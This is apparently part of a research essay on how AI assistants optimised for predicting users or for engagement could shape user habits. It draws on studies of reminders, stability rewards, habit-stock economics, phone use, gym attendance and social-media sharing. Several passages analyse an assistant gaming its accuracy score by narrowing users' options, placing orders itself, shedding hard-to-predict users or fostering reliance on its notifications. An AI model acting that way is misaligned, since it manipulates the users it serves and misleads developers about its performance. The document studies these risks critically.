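Removing options restricts users more than setting a default does. It resembles what Zuboff calls herding, which Shmueli and Tafti describe as controlling key elements of a person's immediate surroundings. If a user is equally likely to pick any of 20 restaurants, the best possible log loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the assistant shows only three of them, the best possible loss falls to ln 3, or about 1.1, although the user is as undecided as before.

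A restaurant recommender can narrow users' options without anyone intending it. Users can click only on what it shows them, so if the next version learns only from those clicks, restaurants that dropped off the list can't get the clicks they need to return. When the full list is restored, users' choices should regain most of their old variety, though users may never have heard of some of the restaurants that were left out.

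The quickest way for an assistant to make a user predictable is to do the task for them. If it sets up a standing order, for example, its forecast of what the user will order is right every day, as long as the developer's log counts the assistant's orders as the user's.

A standing order can also weaken a habit the user already had. The assistant now places the orders, so by Klein's formula the habit fades as if the user had stopped ordering. If the company then withdrew the feature, the user could order less regularly than before they started using it.

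### Losing the users who are hard to predict

An assistant's average accuracy can rise without any user changing, if the less predictable users leave. Imagine 100 users, half of whom order on 95 percent of days and half on 60 percent. Forecasting an order from every user every day is right 77.5 percent of the time. If 30 of the irregular users stop using the assistant, the same forecast is right 85 percent of the time for the remaining 70. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, much of the gain in accuracy seemed to come from this kind of change in who stayed.

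Real apps lose enough users for dropout to affect average accuracy. *Don't Kick the Habit* (Renfree, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) cites a figure of 74 percent of people who stop using a health app after ten uses. If users with less regular behavior leave sooner, average accuracy will climb for months, and a developer could easily read the rise as evidence that users were forming habits.

The users who stay remain just as predictable after the assistant is gone, because it never changed them. An engagement objective discourages this method, since the product loses all future use by anyone who leaves. A company that values both accuracy and use would have to weigh one against the other.

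### Rewarding an agent for a steady partner

Researchers have also built agents with an explicit reward for making someone else's behaviour steadier. In the set-up that Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) describe in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, an agent meets the same partner many times. The partner usually keeps to one strategy during a meeting but may switch before the next, depending on what the agent did. The agent can't see the strategy, so it learns to infer it from the previous meeting. Its reward is

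$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,R_{\text{stable}}, \qquad R_{\text{stable}} = -d(z^{j}, z^{j-1})$$

where z^j is the agent's estimate of the partner's strategy in meeting j, d is the distance between two strategies, and β is the weight on stability. In the version with a fixed list of strategies, d is 1 if the partner has switched and 0 if not. An agent with β = 0.2 does better by giving up anything less than a quarter of a point of task reward to avoid one point of penalty, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

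Wang and colleagues tried this in seven simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a fast car that has to pass a slow one before a hazard in the middle lane. If the agent moves left early enough, the other driver moves right the next time they meet. Otherwise the other driver tries to cut in, in whichever lane the agent took last time. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision.

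In another task, the partner uses a code to tell the agent where to go, and keeps changing the code unless the agent makes a detour to come near. The agent with the stability reward learned to make the detour after about 250 meetings. A comparison agent modelled how the partner's strategy changed but got no reward for stability. It began making the detour after about 1,250 meetings, then stopped because the detour reduced its task reward. Another method rewards an agent for reaching states like those it has seen before, which is closer to a score for predictability. This method often failed to keep the partner's strategy stable.

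These results are somewhat at odds with the idea that agents will readily discover the value of a steady partner. The agents that reliably discovered it had designers who had already built that value into the reward.

A partner can also be predictable without being steady. In several of the tasks, the partner moves to the next point around a circle whenever the agent ends a meeting inside the circle. An agent that knew this rule could predict every move, but the stability reward penalizes each one. A user who alternated between noodles and soup would incur the same penalty, although an assistant that predicted each choice would lose no accuracy.

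The partners were short scripts, and they generally stayed steady only while the agent kept making the right move. If the fast car no longer moves left in time, the other driver goes back to cutting in, so nothing like a habit has formed. Wang and colleagues hope to extend the method to people and expect that steadying a person's strategy could help a robot learn much faster, but they leave open how a robot should do it.

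### When reminders prevent habits

Reminders can make people more regular. In *Reminders make people adhere better to a self-help sleep intervention*, people filled in a median of four sleep diaries a week without reminders, and six or seven with either of two kinds of reminder. The middle half of the results spanned six diaries without reminders and two or three with them. It is easy to forecast whether someone who fills in all seven diaries will fill in the next one, but about as hard as possible for someone who fills in four.

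A reminder may also create the need for the next one. Nobbe, Breitwieser and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword*, followed 85 German pupils aged 10 to 12 who had a vocabulary app for 36 days. One group was due to receive reminders on 16 of those days, in an irregular pattern, and a control group never received any. All the pupils had watched a video about the benefits of spreading out their study. The app's logs showed how often they studied, and the last column gives the lowest expected Brier loss for a forecaster who knew only these averages:

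| Pupils and days | Days with study | Lowest Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 71% | 0.206 |
| Reminder group, days with a reminder | 69% | 0.214 |
| Reminder group, other days | 60% | 0.240 |

Pupils in the reminder group studied more often on days they got a reminder than on days they didn't. Compared with the control group, they studied no more often on reminder days and significantly less often on other days. Judging by these averages, the reminders made pupils slightly harder to predict, although the two groups' overall study rates did not differ reliably.

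If pupils were coming to depend on the reminders, the effect of a reminder should have grown over time. It did grow over the 36 days within the group that received them. The decline on days without a reminder was steeper than in the control group, but not significantly (p = 0.061), and Nobbe and colleagues treat the trends over time as exploratory.

An assistant that learns by trial and error, comparing days with and without reminders, would estimate that each reminder adds nine percentage points of study, and would keep sending them. It would need data from pupils who had never had a reminder to detect that the nine points came from reminded pupils doing worse on days without one.

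Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015), in *Beyond self-tracking and reminders*, tested whether reminders help people form a habit. According to Stawarz's slides for a talk that year, *Health apps*, 133 people agreed to spend 28 days reporting by text message what they ate for lunch. Some got a reminder, some used lunch itself as the cue, and some had no cue. Half of the conditions added positive reinforcement. The 94 people who finished rated how automatic sending the message after lunch had become.

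Reminders helped people repeat the action but hindered habit formation, while using an event as the cue made the action more automatic. Positive reinforcement made no difference. The study lasted only four weeks, a short time for habits to form, and almost three in ten participants dropped out. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently regular prompt will produce a habit.

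Renfree and colleagues interviewed 16 current and former users of Lift, a popular habit app. Half used reminders, but more said that streaks, the app's count of consecutive days, kept them going. One had a streak of about 340 days of prayer. All 16 had stopped using the app for a while or for good. Several said that the behaviours they were tracking lapsed when they stopped using it, and one said these had "all kind of collapsed".

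The interviews can't establish cause, because a new job or a house move often disrupted both the behaviour and the use of the app. But they suggest why a clock-based reminder is a poor substitute for a cue in the person's own routine. One user pointed out that a reminder to do push-ups is useless in a café. The behaviours people changed most successfully were usually small, and often attached to something they already did, such as brushing their teeth.

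A prompt is more likely to lead to a lasting habit if it directs attention to a cue that will still be there when the prompts stop. For example, "Order when you come out of the morning meeting" points to the end of the meeting, while a notification that only offers the usual noodles points to no such cue. Nobbe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pupils who made an if-then plan like this kept up their studying better, and reminders of the plan helped further. The prompts also have to stop eventually. In the first toothbrushing study, Zhang and colleagues sent daily reminders for a week, then one every other day, then none, to see whether people would continue by habit alone.

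Scoring an assistant on accuracy gives it no reason to withdraw its reminders like this, since the user's behavior is harder to predict on days without one. Such scoring may even discourage useful reminders. Zhang and colleagues propose sending a reminder when the system predicts that the user won't brush unprompted, but if the reminder works, the prediction turns out wrong.

### What a habit adds to a reminder

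In the lunch example, the quick methods leave little room for a habit to improve the forecasts. The table gives the share of days on which a forecast of an order is right. It uses the invented numbers from before and assumes that a habit takes 66 days to form and then triggers the order on half of all days.

| What the assistant does | Day 1 | Day 66 | Just after it is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
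| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sends the 11:55 reminder | 95% | 95% | 60%, or less if the user has come to rely on it |
| Orders unless the user cancels | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Places a standing order | 100% | 100% | 60%, or less if an old habit has faded |
| Builds a habit that noon triggers | 60% | 80% | 80%, then falling as the habit fades |

Of the four methods, only building a habit leaves the user more predictable than before, but the assistant gets no credit for this if nobody scores it after it is switched off. While the assistant is running, building a habit ranks last of the four.

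The assistant could combine a habit with the reminder. If the habit triggers the order on half of all days and the reminder leads to an order on 95 percent of the rest, the forecast is right on 97.5 percent of days. The habit then adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 20 without the reminder. More of the incentive to build the habit remains under log loss, which the habit lowers by 0.17 nats a day without the reminder and by 0.08 with it.

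Even that smaller gain depends on the noon habit forming while the reminders continue, and the lunch-message study gives reason to doubt that it can. If the assistant had to phase out the reminders before the habit could form, it would end up with 80 percent accuracy instead of 95.

Deliberate attempts to build habits have had modest results too. *HabitWalk*, a trial on physical activity, cites a review of ten randomized trials in which such programmes raised habit strength by 0.31 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant had a stronger habit than about 62 percent of the comparison group. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, adds that in some research the gains faded over time. These programmes set out to build habits in willing participants, so an assistant that built habits only as a by-product of pursuing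 accuracy would probably do worse.

A habit is more useful to the platform when quick methods can't influence the behaviour, for example because the user has muted notifications or because the behaviour happens away from any screen, like handwashing. A buyer may also need forecasts that stay accurate after the platform stops trying to influence users, and a seller could provide them by changing people more permanently.

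Reminders can also create a different kind of habit. Renfree and colleagues argue that if an action becomes automatic under reminders, the reminder itself triggers it. A user might come to tap "order" whenever the notification appears, without thinking about lunch. This is a habit, with the notification as the context and the tap as the action, but noon alone can't trigger it. It suits an assistant scored on accuracy better than a noon habit does, because the assistant sends the cue and so doesn't have to predict when it will occur. The user's orders stay regular only as long as the assistant keeps sending the notifications.

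## Economic models of habit and who gains from it

A user who orders food at every notification brings the restaurant money whether or not anyone predicts the orders. Economists have modelled how such behaviour builds up, who profits from it and whether it leaves the user worse off. They define "habit" more broadly than psychologists do, as any case where using something more today leads a person to use it more later, whatever the reason. Learning to associate noon with ordering would count, and so would getting better at using the app.

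### The habit stock

Most of these models summarize a person's past use in one number, the *habit stock*:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + c_t$$

Here c is how much the person uses the product in period t, and δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. Klein's formula for habit strength has a similar form, but unlike the habit stock, it has a ceiling, at 1, and counts only repetitions in the usual context.

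The stock affects behaviour through *adjacent complementarity*, which means that past use raises the value of present use enough that people use more now. Two goods are complements if having one makes the other worth more, like hot dogs and buns. Buyalskaya and colleagues explain that adjacent complementarity applies this idea to one good at different times, so yesterday's hot dogs and today's are complements.

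Suppose someone talks to an assistant for c hours a week, where c = 1 + 0.2S, and half of the stock fades each week (δ = 0.5). This user only looks backward and never considers how today's use will affect next week's. With no history, they talk for 1 hour in the first week. The stock is then 1, so they talk for 1.2 hours in the second week and 1.34 in the third. Use stops growing when each week's conversations replace exactly what fades, so that c = 0.5S, or S = 2c. Then

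$$c = 1 + 0.2 \times 2c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.67$$

The habit has raised long-run use from 1 hour a week to 1.67. It also magnifies anything else that raises use. If the company adds a feature that directly adds 0.1 hours a week, long-run use rises by 0.1/0.6, or 0.167 hours a week. A promotion that adds 0.1 hours in a single week leads to another 0.02 hours the next week, 0.014 the week after and so on, for a total of 0.167 hours.

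In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − a/δ), where a is the extra use that each unit of stock causes. If a were as large as δ, use would keep growing until something outside the model stopped it, such as the need to sleep.

### Users who foresee the habit

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, replaced the backward-looking user with one who knows how the habit works and plans accordingly. This user adds the money value of any later harm to the market price of a cigarette, and subtracts the money value of any later benefit from the price of a run. They call an addiction harmful if more past consumption lowers the person's later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Their examples of beneficial addictions include jogging and religion.

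Someone who plans ahead may use less as the stock grows, because the cost of adding to it can grow as well. Near a steady level of use, adjacent complementarity requires

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

where α_cS is how much a larger stock raises the value of one more unit of use, −α_SS is how quickly each addition to the stock becomes more harmful or less beneficial, and σ is how heavily the person discounts the future. People who care less about the future meet this condition more easily, so the same product can be addictive for one person and not for another.

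Strong complementarity can create a threshold. People whose stock starts below it gradually move towards quitting, while people who start above it increase their use until it settles at a high level. A few months of stress can push someone over the threshold and leave them with a lasting addiction, even though they foresaw the consequences throughout.

The main test of the theory is whether expected future prices affect use today. Suppose an assistant's maker announces in March that the subscription price will double in June. Users who expect to talk to it less from June have less reason to build up the habit now, so by this theory they would start cutting back in March. Backward-looking users would not cut back until June.

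### Testing the theory on smokers

In 1994 Becker, Grossman and Murphy reported that Americans bought fewer cigarettes in the year before a price rise, as the theory implies. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubt that smokers could have predicted those prices. States changed their cigarette taxes 160 times between 1973 and 1996, but enacted only 8 of those changes at least a year in advance. When Gruber and Köszegi reran the analysis with taxes instead of prices and gave each state its own trend, smoking appeared to rise, not fall, before tax increases.

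They then ran a better test, using the months between when a state enacted a tax rise and when it took effect. They used American birth records, which show how much each mother smoked and covered about 5,300 births in a typical state and month. Mothers smoked less once a state had enacted a rise, even though cigarettes still cost the same. Cigarette sales rose in the same months, apparently because people stocked up, so sales figures are a poor guide to smoking. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) also supports the theory for adults in general, but younger and less educated people were much more short-sighted.

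These results count against a purely backward-looking model, but they don't show that people carry out their plans, which Becker and Murphy also assume. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey in which 56 percent of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who expected to quit were slightly more likely to be smoking five years later (74 percent) than the ones who expected to continue (72 percent). In one experiment on quitting, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A rational addict would not need that rule, because someone who wanted to smoke less could do so and keep the dollar.

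Buyalskaya and colleagues add evidence against rational addiction from how people shop. A rational addict should buy in bulk at a discount and ration the supply, but people often buy cigarettes and other vices in small quantities. Shorter opening hours for alcohol sales reduce drinking, even though anyone planning ahead could shop earlier. Statistical tests can also appear to confirm the theory when the data contain no habit, as happens in simulations where consumption changes slowly from one period to the next.

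### Temptation, cues and autopilot

Gruber and Köszegi keep the forward-looking smoker but drop the assumption that plans stay the same over time. In their model, people give extra weight to the present:

$$U_t + \beta\sum_{i\ge 1} d^{\,i}\,U_{t+i}$$

U is the satisfaction in each period, d represents ordinary discounting, and β is a number below 1 that further reduces the weight given to satisfaction in all future periods. When β = 1, the consumer is the same as Becker and Murphy's.

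For example, suppose β = 0.7 and there is no ordinary discounting. An hour of late-night conversation with an assistant gives the user 8 points of enjoyment that night and causes 10 points of tiredness the next day. The day before, both lie in the future, so the user values the hour at 0.7 × (8 − 10) = −1.4 and plans an early night. When the evening comes, the enjoyment counts in full and the hour is worth 8 − 0.7 × 10 = 1, so the user stays up. The extra hour also adds to the habit stock, which makes staying up more attractive the next night.

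The two models can fit the same smoking data and still imply very different taxes. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers have already weighed the harm to themselves, so only the harm to others justifies a tax. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that smokers' harm to themselves is about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the harm to others. If smokers' preferences are even modestly inconsistent over time, the tax should be at least $1 a pack higher than the harm to others alone would justify.

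Other models include the context that the habit stock leaves out. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe one by David Laibson, in which a person's satisfaction is u(a − λx) + (1 − a)η. Here a is 1 if the person acts and 0 if not, x is the strength of a cue, λ is how much the cue matters, and η is the value of doing something else. The cue causes a craving that lowers satisfaction. If u rises more steeply at low levels of satisfaction, acting adds more to satisfaction when the cue is present than when it is absent. A notification could therefore make a user more likely to open an assistant but less happy than if it had never arrived. In a more general model by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, some situations trigger an involuntary "hot" state of craving, and preferences also depend on past consumption.

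Laibson built his model around addiction, and cravings are an odd explanation for washing one's hands. Colin Camerer, one of Buyalskaya's co-authors, and his colleagues have a theory called *neural autopilot* that suits everyday habits better. The brain saves effort by repeating an action without deliberation as long as the rewards stay reliable, and a cue need be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Reliability depends on how far rewards differ from what the person expects. If a lunch is good with probability p, and we count a good lunch as 1 and a bad one as 0, the average size of the error is

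$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 for a restaurant that is good half the time, and 0.095 for one that is good 95 percent of the time. By this theory, a company that wants its users to act out of habit has to offer a reliable product. It doesn't have to be the best available, since a restaurant that is always mediocre causes no errors either. The evidence so far is thin. Brain scans suggest that people weigh habit against deliberate choice by how well each has worked, and animals form stronger habits when they are rewarded more often, but schedules with more frequent rewards are usually also more reliable.

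### An experiment on phone use

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit and self-control in the same people. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their combined use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

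The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them a bonus for cutting back. It paid $50 for each hour by which people reduced their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Participants learned of it three weeks before it began, which gave them time to prepare. Compared with people who got no offer, their use changed as follows:

| Three-week period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
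| After the announcement, before the bonus | −5 minutes |
| While the bonus applied | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks after it ended | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The last two rows are the evidence of habit, because nobody was paying for those reductions. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to them equivalent to the habit stock with δ = 0.70 per three-week period and a = 0.34. A cut of 56 minutes should then lead to a cut of 0.34 × 56 = 19 minutes in the next period. The stock carried forward from both periods gives a cut of about 12 minutes in the third period, as in the table.

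People foresaw the habit but hardly acted on it. Participants offered the bonus correctly predicted that their use would stay below its old level after the payments stopped. A rational addict with the same expectations would have cut back by about 16 minutes a day as soon as the researchers announced the bonus. Participants cut back by only 2 minutes, or 12 percent of that, in the second half of the wait before the bonus took effect. Allcott and colleagues consider this period a better guide than the first half, when participants cut back more, because the announcement may have served as a reminder.

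To measure self-control, the researchers let a random 60 percent of participants set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits were optional, but 78 percent of this group still had binding ones in the last weeks of the study. The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three weeks, and people who could follow their own plans without limits would have no reason to do that.

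Habit roughly doubles the effect of these self-control problems. Removing temptation would reduce use by 24 minutes a day at first. As the habit stock shrank, the reduction would grow to 48 minutes, or 31 percent of all use. The multiplier for these apps is 1/(1 − 0.34/0.70), or about 1.94, compared with 1.67 for the backward-looking assistant user.

That long-run figure comes from the model, and one result of the experiment conflicts with it. If the habit stock was shrinking, the effect of the time limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it declined slightly. The participants were also volunteers, studied during the first months of the pandemic. The persistence after the bonus may not reflect habit in the psychological sense. Allcott and colleagues mention cues and automaticity as possible causes, but also learning and the lapse of neglected online friendships.

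### Paying people to go to the gym

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) studied a habit that people generally want. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly go to a gym. Everyone earned $25 for going once in the first week, to get them past obstacles like finding the locker room. Half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks, and 80 percent of this group did.

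Over the eight weeks after the payments ended, people who had received the $100 offer made 0.188 more gym visits a week than the others, a small number but about double the usual attendance in the sample. Almost no participants went to the gym during the four-week winter break, and the habit produced by the month of paid exercise largely disappeared. After the break, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

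Acland and Levy also asked everyone to predict their attendance, once before the paid month and once after. Both groups predicted at least twice as many visits as they made. Both lowered their predictions the second time, but people who had been through the paid month lowered theirs by 0.42 visits a week less. This suggests that they had not expected the month to change them and allowed for the change only once it had happened. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy estimated that the habit made a visit worth an extra $2.60 to these people, who had expected it to add only 16 cents.

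Gym-goers failed to foresee their habit, while phone users foresaw theirs and did little about it, possibly because the phone users had used the same apps for years and most of the gym group were new to regular exercise. But some of the gym group may have foreseen that regular visits would form a habit and only doubted that they would go often enough. Others may have discovered that they liked exercise, or made friends at the gym. Acland and Levy think a holiday is less likely to wipe out those gains than a habit, so the fading is some evidence of habit.

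Either kind of mistake makes it easier for a company to cultivate a habit. Users who don't foresee a habit, or don't act on what they foresee, won't demand a lower price in return for acquiring it, or pay extra if it's a good one. Acland and Levy suggest this is why gyms rarely sell programmes like the paid month in their study, and why fitness boot camps advertise weight loss instead of a lasting habit of exercise.

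### What engagement and accuracy each gain

A company that earns money from each hour of use gains directly from the habit stock. In the assistant example, the habit raises the company's long-run revenue from that user by 67 percent. It also makes every feature or promotion that increases use worth 67 percent more than its immediate effect, and some of the extra use continues after a promotion ends.

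Companies that charge a flat fee, such as gyms with prepaid memberships, earn nothing extra when customers use the service more. Acland and Levy find that overconfidence about future visits makes such gym contracts attractive to customers. A company that sells an AI assistant for a flat monthly price may even lose money on heavy users, since it pays for the computing time each conversation uses. It gains from habit mainly if habitual users are less likely to cancel.

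A company that sells accurate forecasts may gain nothing from the habit stock. To see why, add chance to the example, for weeks when the user is unusually busy or bored:

$$c_t = 1 + 0.2\,S_t + e_t$$

Here e is a random disturbance with variance v, independent from week to week. Without the habit, the best forecast is 1 hour every week, and its expected squared error is v. With the habit, an assistant that knows the user's history can calculate S exactly but can't predict e, so its expected squared error is again v. The habit raises use by two-thirds without making it easier to predict.

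An assistant that didn't know the history would do slightly worse than before. A busy week now lowers the following weeks' use as well, and the variance of weekly use rises to

$$v + 0.2^2 \times \frac{v}{1-0.7^2} \approx 1.08\,v$$

where 0.7 is the share of any change in the stock that survives to the next week. A developer could still mistake this for progress. The share of the variation that a well-informed assistant explains rises from zero to about 7 percent, although its errors are as large as ever.

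Habit helps a seller of accurate predictions only if it reduces the random variation in use. Automaticity could do this, but the habit stock doesn't represent automaticity. Allcott and colleagues' participants used their phones less for weeks after the bonus, which shows that changes in use persist, but not that minutes of use varied less from day to day.

Higher use can also improve accuracy when the assistant makes yes-or-no forecasts of whether someone will open it on a given day, though only for some users. If a habit raises the chance of use from 60 to 80 percent, the best fixed forecast is "yes", and its accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent. If a habit raises the chance from 20 to 40 percent, the best fixed forecast is "no", and its accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent. A company that sells engagement gains the same amount of use in both cases, but one that sells accuracy would prefer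 that the second user not form the habit.

### When a cultivated habit benefits the user

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress that habit alone need not make anyone worse off, since it may reflect learning or investment. Habit does harm when people already use something more than they would have chosen in advance, because it compounds the excess. They suggest asking whether people would choose a feature for their future selves. An entertaining feature makes people want to allow themselves more time later, whereas an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. Both kinds increase use, so researchers can't distinguish them from usage records alone.

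The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks. It values the 24 unwanted minutes a day at an average of about $0.55 an hour (half of $1.09) less than people's time is worth to them. Across 254 million American social media users, the loss is about $20 billion a year. These users also benefit greatly from social media, with estimates of its annual value in the United States running from $50 billion to over $300 billion for a single platform. The loss estimate excludes any effect of years of use on well-being, which the experiment couldn't measure. Over a longer period, people who cut back might find peace of mind or miss their friends.

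An assistant's habits can be weighed in a similar way. Take the user whose noon habit triggers an order on half of all working days and who decides deliberately on the rest. Suppose that deciding takes 50 cents' worth of effort, so the habit saves 25 cents a day on average. Its cost is the orders that the user would have decided against. The last column of the table shows how much the user could regret each of these before the habit did more harm than good:

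| Days on which the user would choose to order | Gain in accuracy from the habit | Days with an unwanted order | Break-even regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 20% | $1.25 |
| 80% | 10 points | 10% | $2.50 |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 2.5% | $10.00 |

The second and third columns match because the forecast improves only on days when the habit overrides what the user would otherwise have decided. A habit that agrees with the user's own choices saves effort with little downside, but it barely improves the assistant's accuracy. The habits that raise accuracy most are those that most often replace the user's judgement. This holds as long as the assistant always forecasts an order and couldn't have foreseen what the user would have decided without the habit.

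A habit that overrides a user's choices can still be good for the user. Someone who wants to exercise but stays on the sofa two evenings out of five would be glad of a habit that took the decision away. The habit then corrects decisions the user would regret, and the gain in accuracy measures a benefit. A cultivated habit helps people when it saves them effort on choices they would have made anyway, or when it holds them to a plan they would endorse in advance. In either case, it has to remain easy to drop when circumstances change, such as when a better restaurant opens or an injury makes exercise unwise. The assistant's accuracy score rises equally whether it correctly predicts an unwanted lunch or a welcome trip to the gym.

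## Habit formation in products built for engagement

Social media sites sell advertising, so a user who keeps coming back out of habit is valuable to them. In *Habits and the electronic herd*, Anderson and Wood (2021) argue that users' habits have contributed to the sites' success, and that the sites encourage those habits by rewarding repeated use. Many of the rewards are likes and comments from other users. A person who posts out of habit should keep posting even if the likes stop. Because some posts get many likes and others get none, researchers can check for this in ordinary use, with something like a reward devaluation test.

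### Do likes matter to habitual posters?

Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, observed 121 Facebook users for a week and collected the 1,907 posts they wrote. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. and counted the reactions and comments on each post. Participants also filled in the twelve-statement Self-Report Habit Index about their posting, so the study measured how automatic their posting was as well as how frequent.

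Anderson and Wood wanted to know whether people post again sooner when others have liked their last post. Their fitted model predicts the wait until the next post:

$$\ln(\text{hours}) = 0.66 + 0.13R - 0.41H + 0.31RH$$

R is the number of positive reactions to the previous post, and H is the person's habit score. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and one standard deviation of R is about eight reactions. The last term lets the effect of reactions depend on habit. Eight more reactions shortened the wait by about 29 percent at the habit score typical of someone who posts twice a week, but had no reliable effect at the score typical of someone who posts every day.

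Anderson and Wood conclude that habitual posters are insensitive to social rewards, but the score they use to represent a strong habit is close to their sample's average. For people whose habit score is one standard deviation above average, their equation gives a coefficient on likes of 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44, which means that these people wait about 55 percent longer to post again after a well-liked post. This may be partly because a post has more time to collect likes when the next one comes later. Among people who post several times an hour, that effect could hide a real tendency to post sooner after being liked.

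The difference habit makes is also small. Its Cohen's f², a standard measure of effect size, is 0.018, which means that letting the effect of likes vary with habit reduces the variation the model can't explain by just under 2 percent. Anderson and Wood found the same pattern, with an f² of only 0.005, when they reanalysed 1.4 million Instagram posts by 1,836 people. They had no measure of automaticity for Instagram, so they used posting frequency, which overlaps with the outcome because people who post often wait less between posts.

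In the Facebook study, people with higher habit scores rated other people's feedback as more important to them and were more likely to say they posted more after getting it. This supports the view that habit, rather than a loss of interest, weakened the effect of likes. It also means a company would get a misleading answer if it asked its most habitual users why they post.

Anderson and Wood found that a 2007 change to Facebook meant to encourage posting did so among occasional users but disrupted frequent posters. This comparison has to allow for chance, since people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next anyway. If the disruption was real, habits have a drawback as well as a benefit for a company that wants engagement. Habitual users need fewer rewards, but a redesign meant to increase use can break their habit.

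### Sharing news out of habit

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) asked whether habit also makes people pay less attention to what they share. In four online studies, 2,476 participants saw 16 headlines in Facebook's format and decided whether they would share each one. They also answered the four-statement automaticity questionnaire about sharing news on Facebook. People with stronger habits shared more headlines of every kind. In the first study, the 15 percent of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 37 percent of the false headlines shared.

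Ceylan and colleagues also conclude that habitual sharers discriminate less between headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines that people with strong and weak habits shared, according to the paper. The odds ratio is the odds of sharing the first kind of headline divided by the odds of sharing the second.

| Headlines compared | Strong habit | Odds ratio | Weak habit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
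| True and false (Study 1) | 43% and 38% | 1.30 | 15% and 6% | 2.85 |
| True and false (Study 2) | 42% and 26% | 2.11 | 13% and 3% | 3.98 |
| Agreeing and disagreeing with own politics (Study 3) | 45% and 16% | 4.27 | 21% and 3% | 9.22 |

Whether habit makes people less discerning depends heavily on how one measures discernment. The odds ratios are lower for people with strong habits in all three studies, but the percentage-point gap between true and false headlines shared is smaller for them only in Study 1. In Study 2, people with strong habits shared 16 points more of the true headlines than of the false ones, while people with weak habits shared 10 points more. In Study 3, the gaps were 29 points for people with strong habits and 18 for people with weak habits.

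Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, published in 2025 by a group that re-examines psychology papers, makes a similar criticism of Study 2. In its example, two people each see eight true headlines and eight false ones. The first shares five true and four false headlines, and the second shares two true and one false. Each makes nine good decisions out of 16, counting both sharing a true headline and not sharing a false one as good. Yet the odds ratio is 1.67 for the first person and 2.33 for the second, so the person who shares less looks more discerning.

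The report also found that the percentages for Study 2 are predictions from a statistical model, and that for people with strong habits they differ from the actual rates by 15 to 24 percentage points. The paper defines a weak habit in that study as a score of 0.87, although the lowest possible score is 1. One of the four questions was about reading news when it should have been about sharing it. Nobody screened out careless participants, and this could have produced the main result, because someone who clicks at random will score about 4 out of 7 for habit, which is high for this sample, and will share true and false headlines equally often.

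Ceylan and colleagues reply that they have since obtained comparable results with attention checks, and that the predictions barely change if they use a score of 1 for a weak habit. Transparent Replications accepts that the findings could be true but considers the evidence inadequate. It also looked briefly at the other studies and found many of the same problems in Studies 1 and 3 and fewer in Study 4. The finding that people with automatic sharing habits share more seems reliable, but it is not very surprising, because the automaticity and frequency of sharing were correlated at 0.58.

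Study 4 matters more here because it tried to create habits. Participants first decided whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and passing over false ones, a second group earned points for doing the opposite, and a third earned nothing. The rewards then stopped, and everyone judged 16 new headlines as they normally would on Facebook. These are the percentages of true and false headlines they shared:

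| Group | During training | After rewards ended |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 45% and 19% | 40% and 24% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 72% and 26% | 66% and 24% |
| Rewarded for misinformation | 48% and 43% | 54% and 33% |

Ceylan and colleagues interpret the lasting difference between the groups as habit. The group rewarded for accuracy continued to favour true headlines. But participants in every group said that sharing accurate information was highly important to them, so people choosing deliberately might also have continued to favour true headlines.

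The group rewarded for misinformation is a better test, because a habit of sharing false headlines would conflict with what its members wanted. That habit didn't persist after the rewards stopped. The gap in favour of true headlines grew from 5 points to 21, wider than the 16 points in the unrewarded group. Both rewarded groups did keep sharing more headlines overall, about 44 or 45 percent compared with 32 percent in the unrewarded group.

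This suggests that rewards can get people to do more of something for at least a short time, even when they don't leave a lasting preference for what the reward favoured. It is weak evidence about habits in the sense used here, since habits usually take weeks of repetition to form and this was 80 quick choices in one sitting.

### Mistaking habit for addiction

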